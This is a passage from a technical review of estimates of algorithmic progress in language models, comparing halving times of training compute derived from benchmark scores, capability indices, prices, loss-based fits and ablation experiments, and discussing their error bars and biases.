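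Errors in the compute figures can also make progress look faster. Only the model that used the least compute to reach each threshold counts, so an estimate that is much too low sets a record, while one that is much too high usually has no effect. Early versions of the analysis gave about 200x a year because of a couple of wrong database entries. The low thresholds have a different flaw, because weaker models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo have no compute estimate. GPT-4, with 21.5 points, is therefore the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, so the line for 5 points starts from a model that used far more compute than 5 points required.

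As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher. That is an efficiency gain of roughly 40x a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model, and it costs more to run because its answers are much longer. The method does not count this extra running cost, which offsets part of the saving in training.

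Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised several objections in the comments. He first argued that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had made up for weak algorithms with a lot of compute. Scher reran the analysis without these models and got a weighted average of 44x and the same median of 16x. Shah withdrew the claim but noted that the average had still changed a lot for what was probably one data point.

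Shah's other objections still hold. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, test questions leak into training data over time, and later models are more likely to rely on long reasoning for their scores. All of these make the fall in training compute look steeper than it is. Even so, Shah thought 3x a year was too low for this kind of progress, and the two made similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, scored 65.9 in September 2025. Scher expected the training compute needed for 65 points to fall 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x, and Shah expected it to fall 13-fold.

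### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher's method measures "catch-up" progress, the term used in the title. It takes the date when a model first reaches a score and measures how soon other models reach that score with less training compute. It does not measure progress at the frontier, meaning how much algorithmic improvements raise the best achievable performance.

Catching up can be much faster, mainly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model BERT with 3% of the training compute. This appears to be a 33-fold gain in efficiency, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT required. A developer whose largest run is 10^25 FLOP can use distillation to reproduce that run's abilities with much less compute, but distillation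 does not give the developer a way to use another 10^25 FLOP to reach abilities that no model yet has.

Rivals also learn from a success that something is possible, and often how to do it. However, if extra compute brings rapidly shrinking returns at the frontier, a better algorithm there may be worth an enormous amount of compute. Scher doubts that returns shrink so quickly when measured by practical tasks rather than by the loss, and nobody has measured the two kinds of progress side by side.

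No developer can distil a transformative model before somebody has trained one, so a two-month halving time for matching last year's models is weak evidence of how fast the compute requirements in a forecast like Cotra's fall.

### Epoch AI's capabilities index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get closer to the frontier. They built the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale:

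score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, the researchers could fit all the capabilities, difficulties and values of α together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The resulting scale can compare two models even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

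They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k is the value of extra compute, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within one family, since a family shares the same training recipe. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

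e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

or a halving time of a little under five months. The weak point is k. The Llama 2 models alone give k = 0.20 and a gain of 4x a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give k = 0.12 and 20x. If compute is worth less, better algorithms must explain more of the improvement. The researchers could not say why Llama 3.1 differs and are more suspicious of it, but they had no good reason to leave it out.

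They also tried other methods, including one nearly the same as Scher's.

| Method | Gain per year | Reported range | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| k from Llama families | 6x | 1x to 50x | 4.6 months |
| The same, following the models with the best algorithms | 9x | 3x to 40x | 3.8 months |
| k from all models together | 2.7x | 1.1x to 6.5x | 8.4 months |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20x | 7x to 40x | 2.8 months |
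| Least compute within a band of capability | 10x | 2x to 400x | 3.6 months |

The 2.7x is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so fitting a line through all of them attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute. For the same reason, it is hard to separate the two effects in the regression. Wide bands are a problem for the last row, as they were for the direct comparisons of loss. Each band spans 0.3 units of capability, which is as much as algorithms add in a year by the study's main estimate.

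Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of these estimates. Scher calls that unprincipled for measuring catch-up, since developers will always use existing models to train new ones. Including distilled models lowers the main estimate only from 6x to 5x, but this is less reassuring than it seems because companies rarely disclose which models they distilled. The study offers somewhat better evidence on tuning for benchmarks. Models' estimated capability was only 0.12 units higher on tests whose results AI companies advertise than on other tests. That difference equals about a fifth of a year's progress and could easily be due to chance.

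Anson Ho's best guess, published by Epoch AI in 2026, is that training efficiency improves about 10x a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Ho calls the evidence shoddy and says the guess might change from day to day. Almost all estimates use compute figures for the main training run alone, because developers publish so little about how much compute post-training uses. Epoch AI gets a slower pace, 2x to 5x a year, from one of the simpler comparisons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

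### Falling prices

Another approach uses prices instead of training compute. If the price of reaching a given score keeps falling, and hardware explains only part of the fall, better algorithms may explain the rest. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected old price lists from the Internet Archive for April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the lowest price per token by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, because reasoning models can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. They found that the price of running a whole benchmark fell 5x to 10x a year. In a quick look at prices per token alone, Scher found a much faster fall of 82x a year.

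They estimated how fast the price fell at a fixed score, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. They then made two adjustments to isolate the effect of better algorithms. First, they looked only at open-weight models, which removes most of the effect of shrinking profit margins. A company that sells a model nobody else can offer may cut its price simply because a competitor appears, but anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should already hold its price near the cost of the computing. Second, they divided out the falling price of hardware.

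| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, hardware removed | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 5.3x | 4.6x | 3.2x | 1.5x to 6.8x |
| OTIS Mock AIME, competition mathematics | 11.7x | 4.7x | 3.3x | 1.4x to 7.9x |

This is the source of the figure of about 3x a year. The hardware adjustment assumes that computing gets 30% cheaper each year, but the source for that number reports 30% more performance per dollar, which makes the same work only 23% cheaper. Using 23% would raise the estimates to about 3.5x and 3.6x, a small change compared with the intervals.

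The choice of models matters much more. With every open-weight model included, the hardware-adjusted rate for science questions is 0.85x a year, meaning the cost rose slightly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues reasonably reply that many models are built for speed or other skills, and that a buyer who cares about cost will ignore them. Still, dropping every model that was a step backwards is bound to make progress look steadier and faster. The pace also depends on the score. Before any adjustment, the price of reaching the highest band of science scores fell 31x a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7x.

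Most importantly, these figures concern the cost of running a model, not training it. A developer can cut running costs by training a small model for longer than usual. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting them tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Prices can therefore fall while the training compute used to reach a given score rises.

### Whether similar numbers measure the same thing

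Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was running at "maybe ~4x/year", up from the 1.68x that corresponds to the 16-month halving time. His guess implies a halving time of 6 months, close to the loss-based estimate of 8 months and the price-based estimate of 7.5. The three sources appear to be independent, but Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that their agreement is a coincidence.

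Byrnes attributes the loss-based figure mostly to a few old innovations that became more valuable as models grew. He attributes the price-based figure mostly to distillation, in which small models are trained on the outputs of larger ones. As the largest models improve, so do the small ones, and a small model soon passes a score that used to require a big one. Amodei's figure includes ways of running training more efficiently on the chips, which do not reduce the number of operations.

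Byrnes suspects that some of those gains get counted twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity. It then buys more chips, and utilisation drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers bring utilisation back to 60%, and they might call this a 1.5x improvement in algorithms. But anyone who multiplies that 1.5x by the growth in the company's computing power will count the same gain twice, because utilisation is only back where it began.

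Byrnes also doubts the figure of 4x a year because it would imply a gain of at least 3,000x over seven years. He puts improvements to the core learning method since 2018, beyond the transformer itself, at less than 10x. This argument is less convincing because Amodei was guessing at the pace in 2025 and said it had probably sped up. Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, says he is unsure what Amodei meant.

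The halving time depends heavily on which gains are counted. Nanochat, a recent model by Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It cost $73 to train, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. The cost fell by about 600x, which is a halving time of nine months. Byrnes roughly guesses that 6x came from cheaper hardware, 2.5x from better use of the chips, 5x from better learning methods and 8x from better training text. Only the last two reduce the number of operations. Together they make 40x, which is a halving time of about 16 months. The learning methods alone would give a halving time of three years.

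Tadepalli, by contrast, treats the price-based 3.2x and the loss-based 2.7x as confirming each other, and averages them with two other estimates to get about 2.5x a year. He gives the cost of running models half the weight, which suits his question of how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run. But Byrnes's reading of the evidence is stronger. Training and running costs can move in opposite directions, so a similar rate for one is weak evidence for the other. The intervals are also wide enough that estimates of two unrelated quantities could easily be this close. Estimates from benchmark scores and training compute, which come closest to measuring the halving time as Cotra used it, mostly give faster rates.

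### Whether the pace has changed

Capabilities have been rising faster since 2024. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the best models' capabilities. The bend fell in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. Their test is not very strict, since it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. But the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, has also been growing faster. It doubled every 196 days over 2019 to 2025 and every 131 days since 2023, according to figures Tadepalli takes from the independent evaluator METR.

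Newer data are consistent with this. The public version of the index uses a larger scale, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led it with 166 points in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated growth at about 15.5 points a year, up from about 8 before 2024, as Tech Jack Solutions reported.

Evidence from inside the companies is less clear. In November 2026 METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, which includes unreleased models. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, METR warned that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 no significant speed-up in its own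 progress, according to Decrypt's article that month, "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet".

Neither company's figure is a halving time, because capabilities also rise when developers use more compute. The value of k found by Ho, Denain and colleagues lets us roughly separate the contribution of compute from that of better algorithms and data. Training compute for the largest models has grown about 4.5x a year, which would add 0.25 units of capability a year. Better algorithms and data add about 0.30, and the total matches the 0.55 units a year that the study found over its whole period. If compute had added 0.25 every year, the bend in 2024 would mean that the yearly gain from algorithms jumped from about 1.8x to 13x. If developers also put more compute into post-training, which outsiders can't count, the jump was smaller.

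## Why the published error bars are wide

Anson Ho reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in 2026 and called the error bars "almost comically wide". Across the studies he reviewed, they span efficiency gains of about 1.1x to 300x a year, or halving times from more than seven years down to six weeks.

Most of these intervals come from resampling the models in a dataset and refitting a formula. They measure how much the estimate depends on which models researchers collected. They don't account for the possibility that the formula is wrong, that testing methods changed over the years, or that developers with better algorithms also chose different amounts of compute.

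### Too few comparable models

Ho and colleagues could use only a little over half of the language models they collected, because many papers do not report the number of parameters or the amount of training text. They also found few models from before 2017. This adds more uncertainty than a shortage of recent models would, because the earliest models constrain the slope of a trend over time the most.

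Several models from one paper add less information than their number suggests. The paper on OPT, a family of language models from Meta, supplied 14 models to the original collection. When the researchers measured how similar the formula's errors were within a paper, they found a correlation of about 0.45. For estimating an average, n models with correlation ρ are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. At 0.45, the 14 OPT models are worth about two. Three models, the most that the main analysis keeps from any paper, are worth 1.6.

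The ends of the intervals are also rough. Both the image study and the language study used 100 bootstrap datasets, so each end of a 95% interval depends on the two or three most extreme results. Erdil and Besiroglu give intervals for both the halving time and the yearly growth in effective compute, which should match exactly after conversion if they came from the same resamples. The growth interval, 24.6% to 215%, converts to halving times of 3.9 to 34 months, but the published halving-time interval is 3.6 to 25 months. The upper end apparently moved by about nine months between one set of draws and another.

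### Several answers that fit almost equally well

Erdil and Besiroglu had a further problem with their 124 image models. A fitting program searches for the coefficients that make the observed scores most probable, but here several very different sets of coefficients fit almost equally well. Slightly different data could make another set the best fit, which would change the estimates sharply.

This happened in 2% to 5% of the bootstrap datasets, depending on the version of the formula. A 95% interval leaves out only 2.5% of the results at each end, so even a few jumps are enough to move its limits a long way.

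The researchers stopped the jumping by adding priors, which are assumptions about the coefficients made before looking at the data. Each prior was a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for the two constants and apparently 0.3 for the four slopes, which measure the effects of compute, data and time. The researchers chose these widths by testing which ones gave the best predictions for models left out of the fit.

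All four estimated slopes are below 0.16, so the priors have a fairly small effect on them. Still, the interval of 4 to 25 months depends partly on the priors and would have been wider without them.

### Compute, data and calendar year rise together

Developers adopted better algorithms in the same years that they increased compute and training text, so it is hard to determine with a formula which of these made the models better.

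An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the logarithm of the loss falls by 0.12 a year, and every developer increases compute by 4.1x a year, the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models. Let b be the benefit of more compute and a the yearly benefit of better algorithms. Then

a + b × ln 4.1 = 0.12

and the halving time is ln 2 × b/a years. Many pairs of a and b fit equally well:

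| Benefit of compute (b) | Yearly benefit of algorithms (a) | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.078 | 3.2 months |
| 0.05 | 0.049 | 8.4 months |
| 0.07 | 0.021 | 27 months |

If compute really grew in lockstep like this, we couldn't tell which row is right, no matter how many models we measured. An estimate is possible because developers train models of different sizes in the same year. The more closely model size tracks the year, the less precise the estimate is.

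Newer data have the same weakness. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, so its estimate includes gains from post-training. It divides the growth in task length by the benefit of compute, then subtracts the growth in compute. The result is an efficiency gain of about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 37x. The upper end is so high largely because the benefit of compute is uncertain, and dividing by a small value implies a large gain from algorithms.

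A similar tangle exists inside the language-model formula, which has one yearly gain for the use of parameters and another for the use of data. In the preprint, the estimates from Ho and colleagues were:

| Yearly gain | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| In the use of parameters | 0.004 | −0.058 to 0.032 |
| In the use of data | 0.036 | −0.002 to 0.080 |

Neither gain is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own, but the halving time that combines them does indicate progress. The two gains added up to more than zero in 95.2% of 1,000 bootstrap datasets. Their errors partly cancel in the sum because the two estimates are negatively correlated.

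The data show that models improved, but cross-validation also doesn't establish whether developers were getting more out of parameters or out of text. A formula that allows no progress in the use of parameters had an average squared error of 0.0487 on left-out models. The error was 0.0493 for a formula that allows no progress in the use of data, and 0.0486 for the preferred formula, which allows both. In the conference version, both restricted formulas did slightly better than the preferred one.

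(The conference version's 90% interval for the data gain, 0.017 to 0.082, excludes zero. The text still describes both gains as insignificant, which may be true at the stricter 95% level.)

The preprint's interval without transformers, −30.6 to 34.8 months, shows only that algorithms improved in some bootstrap datasets and got worse in others. A halving time is one divided by a rate, so progress just above zero gives a very long halving time, and progress just below zero gives a very long negative one. Read as an ordinary range, the interval would include a halving time of zero months, which means infinitely fast progress, but exclude one of four years, which means slow progress. The conference version's 90% interval of −11.7 to 8.0 months is narrower but no more informative.

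### The choice of formula

Resampling with a single formula leaves out the possibility that another formula is better, so the intervals widen when Ho and colleagues combine several. In the preprint, the longest halving time in the 95% interval is about three times the shortest for the preferred formula and about twelve times the shortest for the combined formulas. In the conference version, these ratios are six and 27. If the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the choice of formula accounts for roughly 70% to 80% of the total variance. That figure is probably a little high, because some of the other formulas may also give noisier results than the preferred one.

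Cross-validation cannot narrow the choice of formula much. In the preprint, the formulas in which efficiency improves with time had errors between 0.048 and 0.054 at their best settings. They predict a left-out model's loss nearly equally well but give different halving times, because the halving time depends on how much of the improvement each formula attributes to compute and how much to the passage of time. Predicting the loss mostly does not require getting that division right.

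Even with the preferred formula, the result depends on how the researchers count repeated training text. When they counted every repeat in full, the conference version's 95% interval for the halving time was 0.9 to 22.0 months. But many papers did not report how many passes they made over the text, and assuming a single pass for those papers changed the interval to −7.3 to 20.2 months. Under that definition, the study has no statistically significant evidence of progress, though Ho and colleagues reasonably distrust this way of counting.

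The preferred formula also assumes that the benefit of extra compute is fixed over time, although one formula in the combined estimate allows it to change. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tests this assumption using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It finds a higher benefit in every later period than in the year from late 2022, but none of the increases is statistically significant. However, the test could easily miss a real change. The estimated benefit in the first period is 0.642 with a standard error of 0.252, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.15 to 1.14. One of the later increases is 0.128, a fifth of the initial value, which is small relative to that uncertainty. If the benefit did change, there may be no single halving time to estimate.

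### Inconsistent tests

Perplexity scores from different papers are not fully comparable, even on the same test. Ho and colleagues list several causes and give an example of how large each can be. They also estimate that a year of better algorithms lowers perplexity by about 10%, which puts the examples on a common scale:

| Difference between papers | Effect on perplexity in one example | Equivalent progress |
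|---|---|---|
| Splitting text into pieces of words instead of whole words | 30% lower | 3.4 years |
| Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data | 32% lower | 3.7 years |
| Undoing the test's unusual text formatting | 10% lower | 1 year |
| Moving through the test text in larger steps, to save compute | 10% higher | −1 year |

Such differences would only add noise if they were random, but they bias the estimate if later papers tended to use methods that give better scores. The switch to pieces of words, for instance, happened around the time of the first GPT models. A one-time drop of 30%, spread over the study's eleven years, is a little over 3% a year, about a third of the measured gain.

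The real bias is probably much smaller, because most models tested on the same text used vocabularies of a similar size. Adding a term for vocabulary size barely changed the preprint's halving time, from 8.4 to 8.0 months. Ho and colleagues also argue that testing methods are unlikely, on average, to have changed enough each year to explain a yearly gain of 10%. They seem right that there was progress, but a smaller change in testing methods could still make the halving time a few months too short.

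Context length, the amount of earlier text a model can see when it predicts the next token, is harder to dismiss. Later models could usually see more, which makes prediction easier. Ho and colleagues calculate from published measurements that longer contexts reduced the loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. If all of that should be subtracted from the measured gain, the preprint's halving time would rise from 8.4 months to between 9 and 21 months.

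Whether gains from longer contexts should count as algorithmic progress is partly a matter of definition. Ho and colleagues suggest that longer contexts may be an important form of algorithmic progress, since several recent inventions were designed to make them practical. But giving an existing design more text to look at during the test also improves its score, without any better algorithm. The researchers did not control for context length, so they cannot separate these gains from those due to better algorithms.

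### Selection bias

The formulas treat all models from one year as equally advanced. Researchers know this is false, but the differences between developers would mostly add noise if they were unrelated to how much compute each developer used. Whitfill argues that they probably are related, because developers choose the size of a training run after seeing how well their algorithms work in smaller experiments.

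If the developers with the best algorithms also train the largest models, the estimated pace of algorithmic progress will be too slow. Large models then score well because of both their size and their better methods, but the formula attributes the whole advantage to size. It therefore overestimates how much compute helps, and attributes too much of the improvement over the years to growing compute and too little to better algorithms. Whitfill finds this link between algorithms and model size plausible because companies with very large datasets tend to have strong engineering in general.

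The opposite pattern, in which developers with better algorithms do smaller training runs, makes the estimate too fast. Whitfill imagines that Anthropic has much better algorithms than xAI and can release the leading model with a modest amount of data. If Anthropic only wants to be in the lead, it has no reason to pay for more. The largest runs then belong to developers with worse algorithms and perform poorly for their size. Compute therefore seems less useful than it is, and the formula attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

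Whitfill proves this relationship for a simplified formula that includes only training data, then uses simulations to measure the error. He takes the real dataset sizes and publication years from the language-model study and generates artificial losses using a known rate of progress of 45% a year. He adds differences in algorithm quality between developers, varies how strongly they correlate with dataset size, and fits the formula 1,000 times for each correlation.

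| Correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size | Estimated rate | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% a year | 50 months |
| True rate in the simulation | 45% a year | 18 months |
| −0.5 | 93% a year | 9 months |

The halving times assume continuous compounding, as the formula does. At stronger correlations, the error reaches about a factor of four. Whitfill warns against taking the exact sizes too seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed developers differ. But in the last row, a true halving time of a year and a half would be measured as 9 months, close to the published estimate, and resampling the same models would not reveal the error.

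Whitfill says the direction of the bias is hard to know, but his one piece of numerical evidence suggests that the published rate of progress is too high. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed, and so avoid selection bias, give an exponent for data of about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the language-model study. The estimated rate is the yearly gain divided by this exponent, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 reduces the estimate to about one-ninth.

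Selection bias probably cannot explain a gap that large. In Whitfill's own equations, the bias changes how the formula divides the yearly improvement between growing datasets and better algorithms, but leaves the total the same. If g is the yearly growth in the logarithm of dataset size, the preprint's coefficients therefore require

0.04 × g + 0.036 = 0.37 × g + true yearly gain from algorithms

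On this reading, the true gain is negative if datasets grow by more than about 12% a year. Developers have expanded their training text far faster than that, so algorithms would have to have got worse for a decade.

Other differences must account for much of the gap. The 0.37 exponent comes from a law with a constant E, the loss that remains however much data a model has, and it describes only the part of the loss above E. The 0.04 exponent comes from a formula without that constant, so it describes the whole loss, which falls more slowly in percentage terms. Ho and colleagues tried adding E and got nearly the same exponents, but their estimate of E was about zero, so little can be concluded from the test. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and notes that the two studies could differ for many reasons.

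The evidence weakly suggests that the published pace is too fast, and nobody knows by how much. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, accepts the general criticism and calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

Some later estimates avoid part of the problem. In the study behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated the benefit of compute only from models that share a training recipe, so differences between developers cannot distort the estimate.

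### What more data would narrow

Including more models would reduce the sampling uncertainty. Quadrupling the number of independent models typically halves the width of an interval on a logarithmic scale. For the conference version's preferred formula, this would narrow the interval from 2.4 to 14.8 months to roughly 4 to 10 months. A larger dataset would also make the fit less likely to jump between distant peaks. Complete records of parameters and training passes would remove some of the guesswork about what counts as data.

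Early models and models of unusual size for their year would be the most useful additions to the data, since they help separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. Researchers cannot find many more of either in old papers, because nobody published a huge language model in 2014 and newer models often lack public compute figures. Someone would have to train the missing models, for example by using a modern amount of compute on an old design.

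Adding more models of the same kind would not remove selection bias. Whitfill's result concerns the error that remains in an infinitely large sample, so more data would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Nor would more data correct for tests that became easier over the years, or for assumptions that all the candidate formulas share.

Whitfill suggests that researchers could assign compute or algorithms at random in experiments, or look for an outside event that changed how much compute developers used without changing the quality of their algorithms. A delayed chip delivery might be one. In a later post for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are now the best way to get better evidence.

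## How model scale, the choice of baseline and training data change the rate

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports some experiments of the kind that Ho and Whitfill call for. Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new kinds of language model to find out which innovations make up the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues calculated. Most of the gain they could explain comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and the value of that switch depends heavily on how much compute a developer uses. The halving time for language models therefore depends on the size of the training run and on the older method chosen for comparison. It also depends on whether better training text counts as algorithmic progress.

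### Removing innovations one at a time

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters and made variants by replacing a single part with an older or alternative version. They compared the compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all of them could reach. A modern transformer needs about 10^15 FLOP to do so.

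| Part of the model or its training | Older or alternative version | Modern version | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model rescales its internal signals | After each block of calculations | Before each block | 1.87x |
| Rule for adjusting the parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.67x |
| How the model tracks word order | Sinusoidal encoding | Rotary encoding | 1.44x |
| Function applied inside each layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17x |
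| How the model rescales its signals | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09x |
| Learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Cosine decay | under 1.05x |

These gains do not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer in which they reversed four of the changes at once, but not the change to the parameter-adjustment rule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They attribute the shortfall to parts from the same period working well together, so that putting one old part into a modern model does more damage than going back to the whole old design. Some of the shortfall may also come from the measurement. The 1.33x figure comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Comparing individual training runs, which is apparently how they measured the separate changes, gives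 2.7x.

Moving from an LSTM to the modern transformer gives a gain of 7.9x at this scale. For changes they did not test, Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from other studies: about 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks; up to 3x for better training text; and about 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to 76x, about 1/290 of the 22,000x they set out to explain.

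### An advantage that grows with compute

An ablation at one small size cannot reveal whether an innovation becomes more valuable in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained modern transformers, retro transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate separately for each family. They then subtracted 1.9 from every loss, their estimate of the loss that no model could get below, and fitted a scaling law to what was left:

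| Model | Loss above 1.9, with training compute C |
|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 / C^0.093 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 / C^0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 / C^0.067 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the innovations since 2017 give about the same gain at any size. The LSTM's exponent is smaller, which means that extra compute improves it more slowly. Setting the LSTM's loss equal to the retro transformer's shows how many times as much compute the LSTM needs:

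LSTM compute / transformer compute = (39.7 / 74.9)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ 0.000077 × C^0.33

Here C is the transformer's compute, and each tenfold increase in it roughly doubles the transformer's advantage. The table below follows from this formula. Its third column multiplies the advantage by 2.6, the combined gain that Gundlach and colleagues use for mixture-of-experts models and the post-2017 changes. The last column spreads the total over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023.

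| Transformer's training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Total gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 6.5x | 17x | 32 months |
| 10^17 FLOP | 29x | 76x | 21 months |
| 10^19 FLOP | 130x | 350x | 16 months |
| 10^21 FLOP | 600x | 1,600x | 12 months |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 1,400x | 3,600x | 11 months |

The same innovations over the same years thus imply a halving time of almost three years for a very small training run and less than one year for a large one. For the very small run, algorithms improved by less than the 32x that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for hardware over ten years. A higher performance threshold requires a larger run, so the choice of threshold also affects the halving time through scale.

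Other research only partly supports the difference in exponents. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models that also found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs, but several other studies found that a model's design hardly changes its exponent. They also cite an estimate by Sanderson and colleagues that the transformer made training 20 to 50 times more efficient at about 10^19 FLOP, while the fitted curves give 130 times at that scale.

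They also say Ho and colleagues reported a 60x gain from the transformer. The nearest figure in that paper is 61x, which Hernandez and Brown measured in translation. Ho and colleagues' own estimate was only about 7x. Their formula lowers every transformer's loss by the same percentage, so it could not have captured an advantage that grows as quickly as in these experiments.

### The 3,360-fold total

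To get a total for 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of a notable model's budget that year. It has three parts:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

Replacing LSTMs with transformers sized according to Kaplan's scaling law improves efficiency 352x. Switching to Hoffmann's law, which recommends smaller models and more text, adds a further factor of 3.7, and everything else adds a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is 3,360x over 11 years, which is about 2.1x a year, or a halving time of 11 months.

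The first two parts depend on scale. In logarithmic terms, they together make up 88% of the gain (ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) = 0.88), and the transformer alone makes up 72%.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3.7x rather than measuring it. They assumed that Hoffmann's law is correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's advice. By their formula, switching from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's gains 1.2x at 10^20 FLOP and about 46x at 10^25 FLOP. Ho and colleagues found a gain of 4x at most, even for PaLM. Developers may not have followed Kaplan's advice so closely, and Gundlach and colleagues say that for many models nobody knows which rule the developers used.

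This uncertainty does not affect the total. The retro transformers in the experiments already followed Hoffmann's law, so the measured gap between them and the LSTMs is the full 352 × 3.7. If switching laws contributed less, the transformer would account for more of that gap.

### How far the total can be trusted

The largest LSTM in the experiments used about 10^17 FLOP. To match a retro transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, an LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much, or 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. This estimate extrapolates the LSTM curve eight orders of magnitude beyond the last measurement. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, called even a five-order extrapolation heroic and pointed out that the effect of scale might change with scale. The research team had little compute, and its final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

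Over such a distance, a small error in the exponents has a large effect. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in each direction. If the curves must still match the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP, the total efficiency gain ranges from 485x to 35,860x (halving times of 15 and 9 months). Without that condition, it ranges from 17x to 2,160,000x (32 and 6 months). The first range is more sensible because the second includes curves that don't fit the measured losses.

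The statistical error in the exponents is at most 0.001, much smaller than 25%. Tuning is a bigger concern, because better settings for large LSTMs could make their curve steeper and shrink the transformer's advantage. Researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. Similarly, researchers long thought that SGD, an older rule for adjusting parameters, was inherently worse than AdamW for transformers, until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap with better settings.

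The experiments could also understate the transformer's advantage. They used passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers may gain more from long passages than LSTMs do.

According to Epoch AI, an earlier version of the paper gave 2.23x a year, which compounds to about 6,800x over 11 years. The revision halved that total but lengthened the halving time only from 10 months to 11.

The dates also don't match. Gundlach and colleagues treat the 22,000x as the gain from 2012 to 2023 and conclude that their experimental total falls short of it by a factor of 6.5, but Ho and colleagues calculated the figure for 2014 to 2023. At an 8-month halving time, the gain over 11 years would be about 93,000x, which is 28 times the experimental total.

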